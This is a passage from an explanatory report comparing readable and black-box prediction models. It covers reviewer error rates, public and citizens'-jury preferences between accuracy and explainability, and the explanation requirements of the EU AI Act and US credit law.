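e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o.

Overruling even a small share (o) of correct predictions matters, because they far outnumber errors. A reviewer who catches seven of the hyperblocks' 23 errors leaves 16. If the reviewer also overrules five of the 660 correct predictions (0.8%), the total rises to 21 errors, the same as for the forest with no review.

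When errors have different costs, the comparison should use total cost instead of the number of errors. At Scania's costs, cancelling one correct alarm is as expensive as making 50 unnecessary checks. A reviewer who mostly cancels alarms could therefore raise both accuracy and total cost.

Readability does not guarantee that c_T is higher than c_B. In some of the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula corrected its mistakes less than people who could not. If that happens, the readable model is the worse choice even when both models are equally accurate. A hospital could estimate these shares before choosing a model by giving reviewers old cases with known outcomes, showing half the reviewers the readable model and half the black box, and counting the errors they caught and the correct predictions they overruled.

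The formula leaves out repairs that an expert makes before anyone uses the model. Correcting the asthma curve changes the predictions for every asthma patient at once, so a reviewer doesn't have to notice each case. It also removes an error that counts as correct on the test data. The formula therefore understates the value of a readable model when the records reflect past treatment or decisions.

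### What does the public prefer?

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of how 2,475 non-experts in the US and the UK weigh interpretability against accuracy. In the first study, 170 people rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4 out of 5 across 20 uses, with medians of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In a later study, average ratings stayed well above the midpoint for systems that were 60% to 90% accurate.

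In studies of 112 and 1,344 people, participants on average favoured accuracy over explainability when they had to trade one for the other. They moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They favoured accuracy more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, although they had also rated explanations as most important in these conditions.

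The preference was modest, with the average answer about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and the effect of the stakes was very small in the larger study. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless, so answers on the slider are weak evidence of whether people would give up one point of accuracy for a rule they could read. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made it more attractive.

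van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on a slower and better-informed process. Two citizens' juries in England, with 18 members each, spent five days hearing experts and discussing four scenarios. In each scenario they voted for one of three systems.

| Scenario | Below human accuracy, full explanation | Human-level accuracy, partial explanation | Above human accuracy, no explanation |
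|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors thought a kidney patient mainly needs a good match. One comment from the Coventry jury's group discussions was, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can use an explanation to do better next time. Jurors also worried more about bias in data on hiring and crime than in medical data. High stakes alone can't explain these votes, because decisions about offenders also have serious consequences.

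The choice of witnesses may have influenced the result. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney. In the others, they heard from people who would use the systems but not from people affected by the decisions. The organisers also fixed the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice. Even so, the votes suggest that the public would accept a loss of accuracy more readily where people can contest a decision or learn from it than in diagnosis.

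### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act and US credit law both require some form of explanation, but neither requires a readable model. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions.

Article 13 does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A classifier that diagnoses breast cancer would normally fall into the second group.

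Article 13 does not restrict the type of model, so a post-hoc explanation can help a provider comply with it. An unfaithful explanation would not help, because it would lead the organisation using the model to misinterpret the output.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest on the output of a system listed in Annex III, so it would not normally cover the breast cancer classifier. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*, EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

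This right appears to apply from 2 August 2026. That is the general start date in the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), and the July regulation did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

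A post-hoc explanation can probably satisfy Article 86 as well, because the article entitles people to the main elements of the decision, not the model's full calculation. It does not specify how closely the explanation must match what the model did. Rudin raised the same doubt about the EU's data protection law and warned that poor explanations could undermine a right to an explanation.

US credit law is stricter on this point. As van der Veer and colleagues note, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone a loan. Telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. With a points-based score, the lender can list the features on which the applicant lost the most points. With a black box, the lender needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to divide the score among the features. The act does not forbid this, but the reasons must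 be the real ones, so a plausible explanation that names the wrong features would not comply.

Some lenders could avoid trading accuracy for readability. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which contestants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize. According to Rudin, readable models predicted as well as the black boxes on FICO's data.
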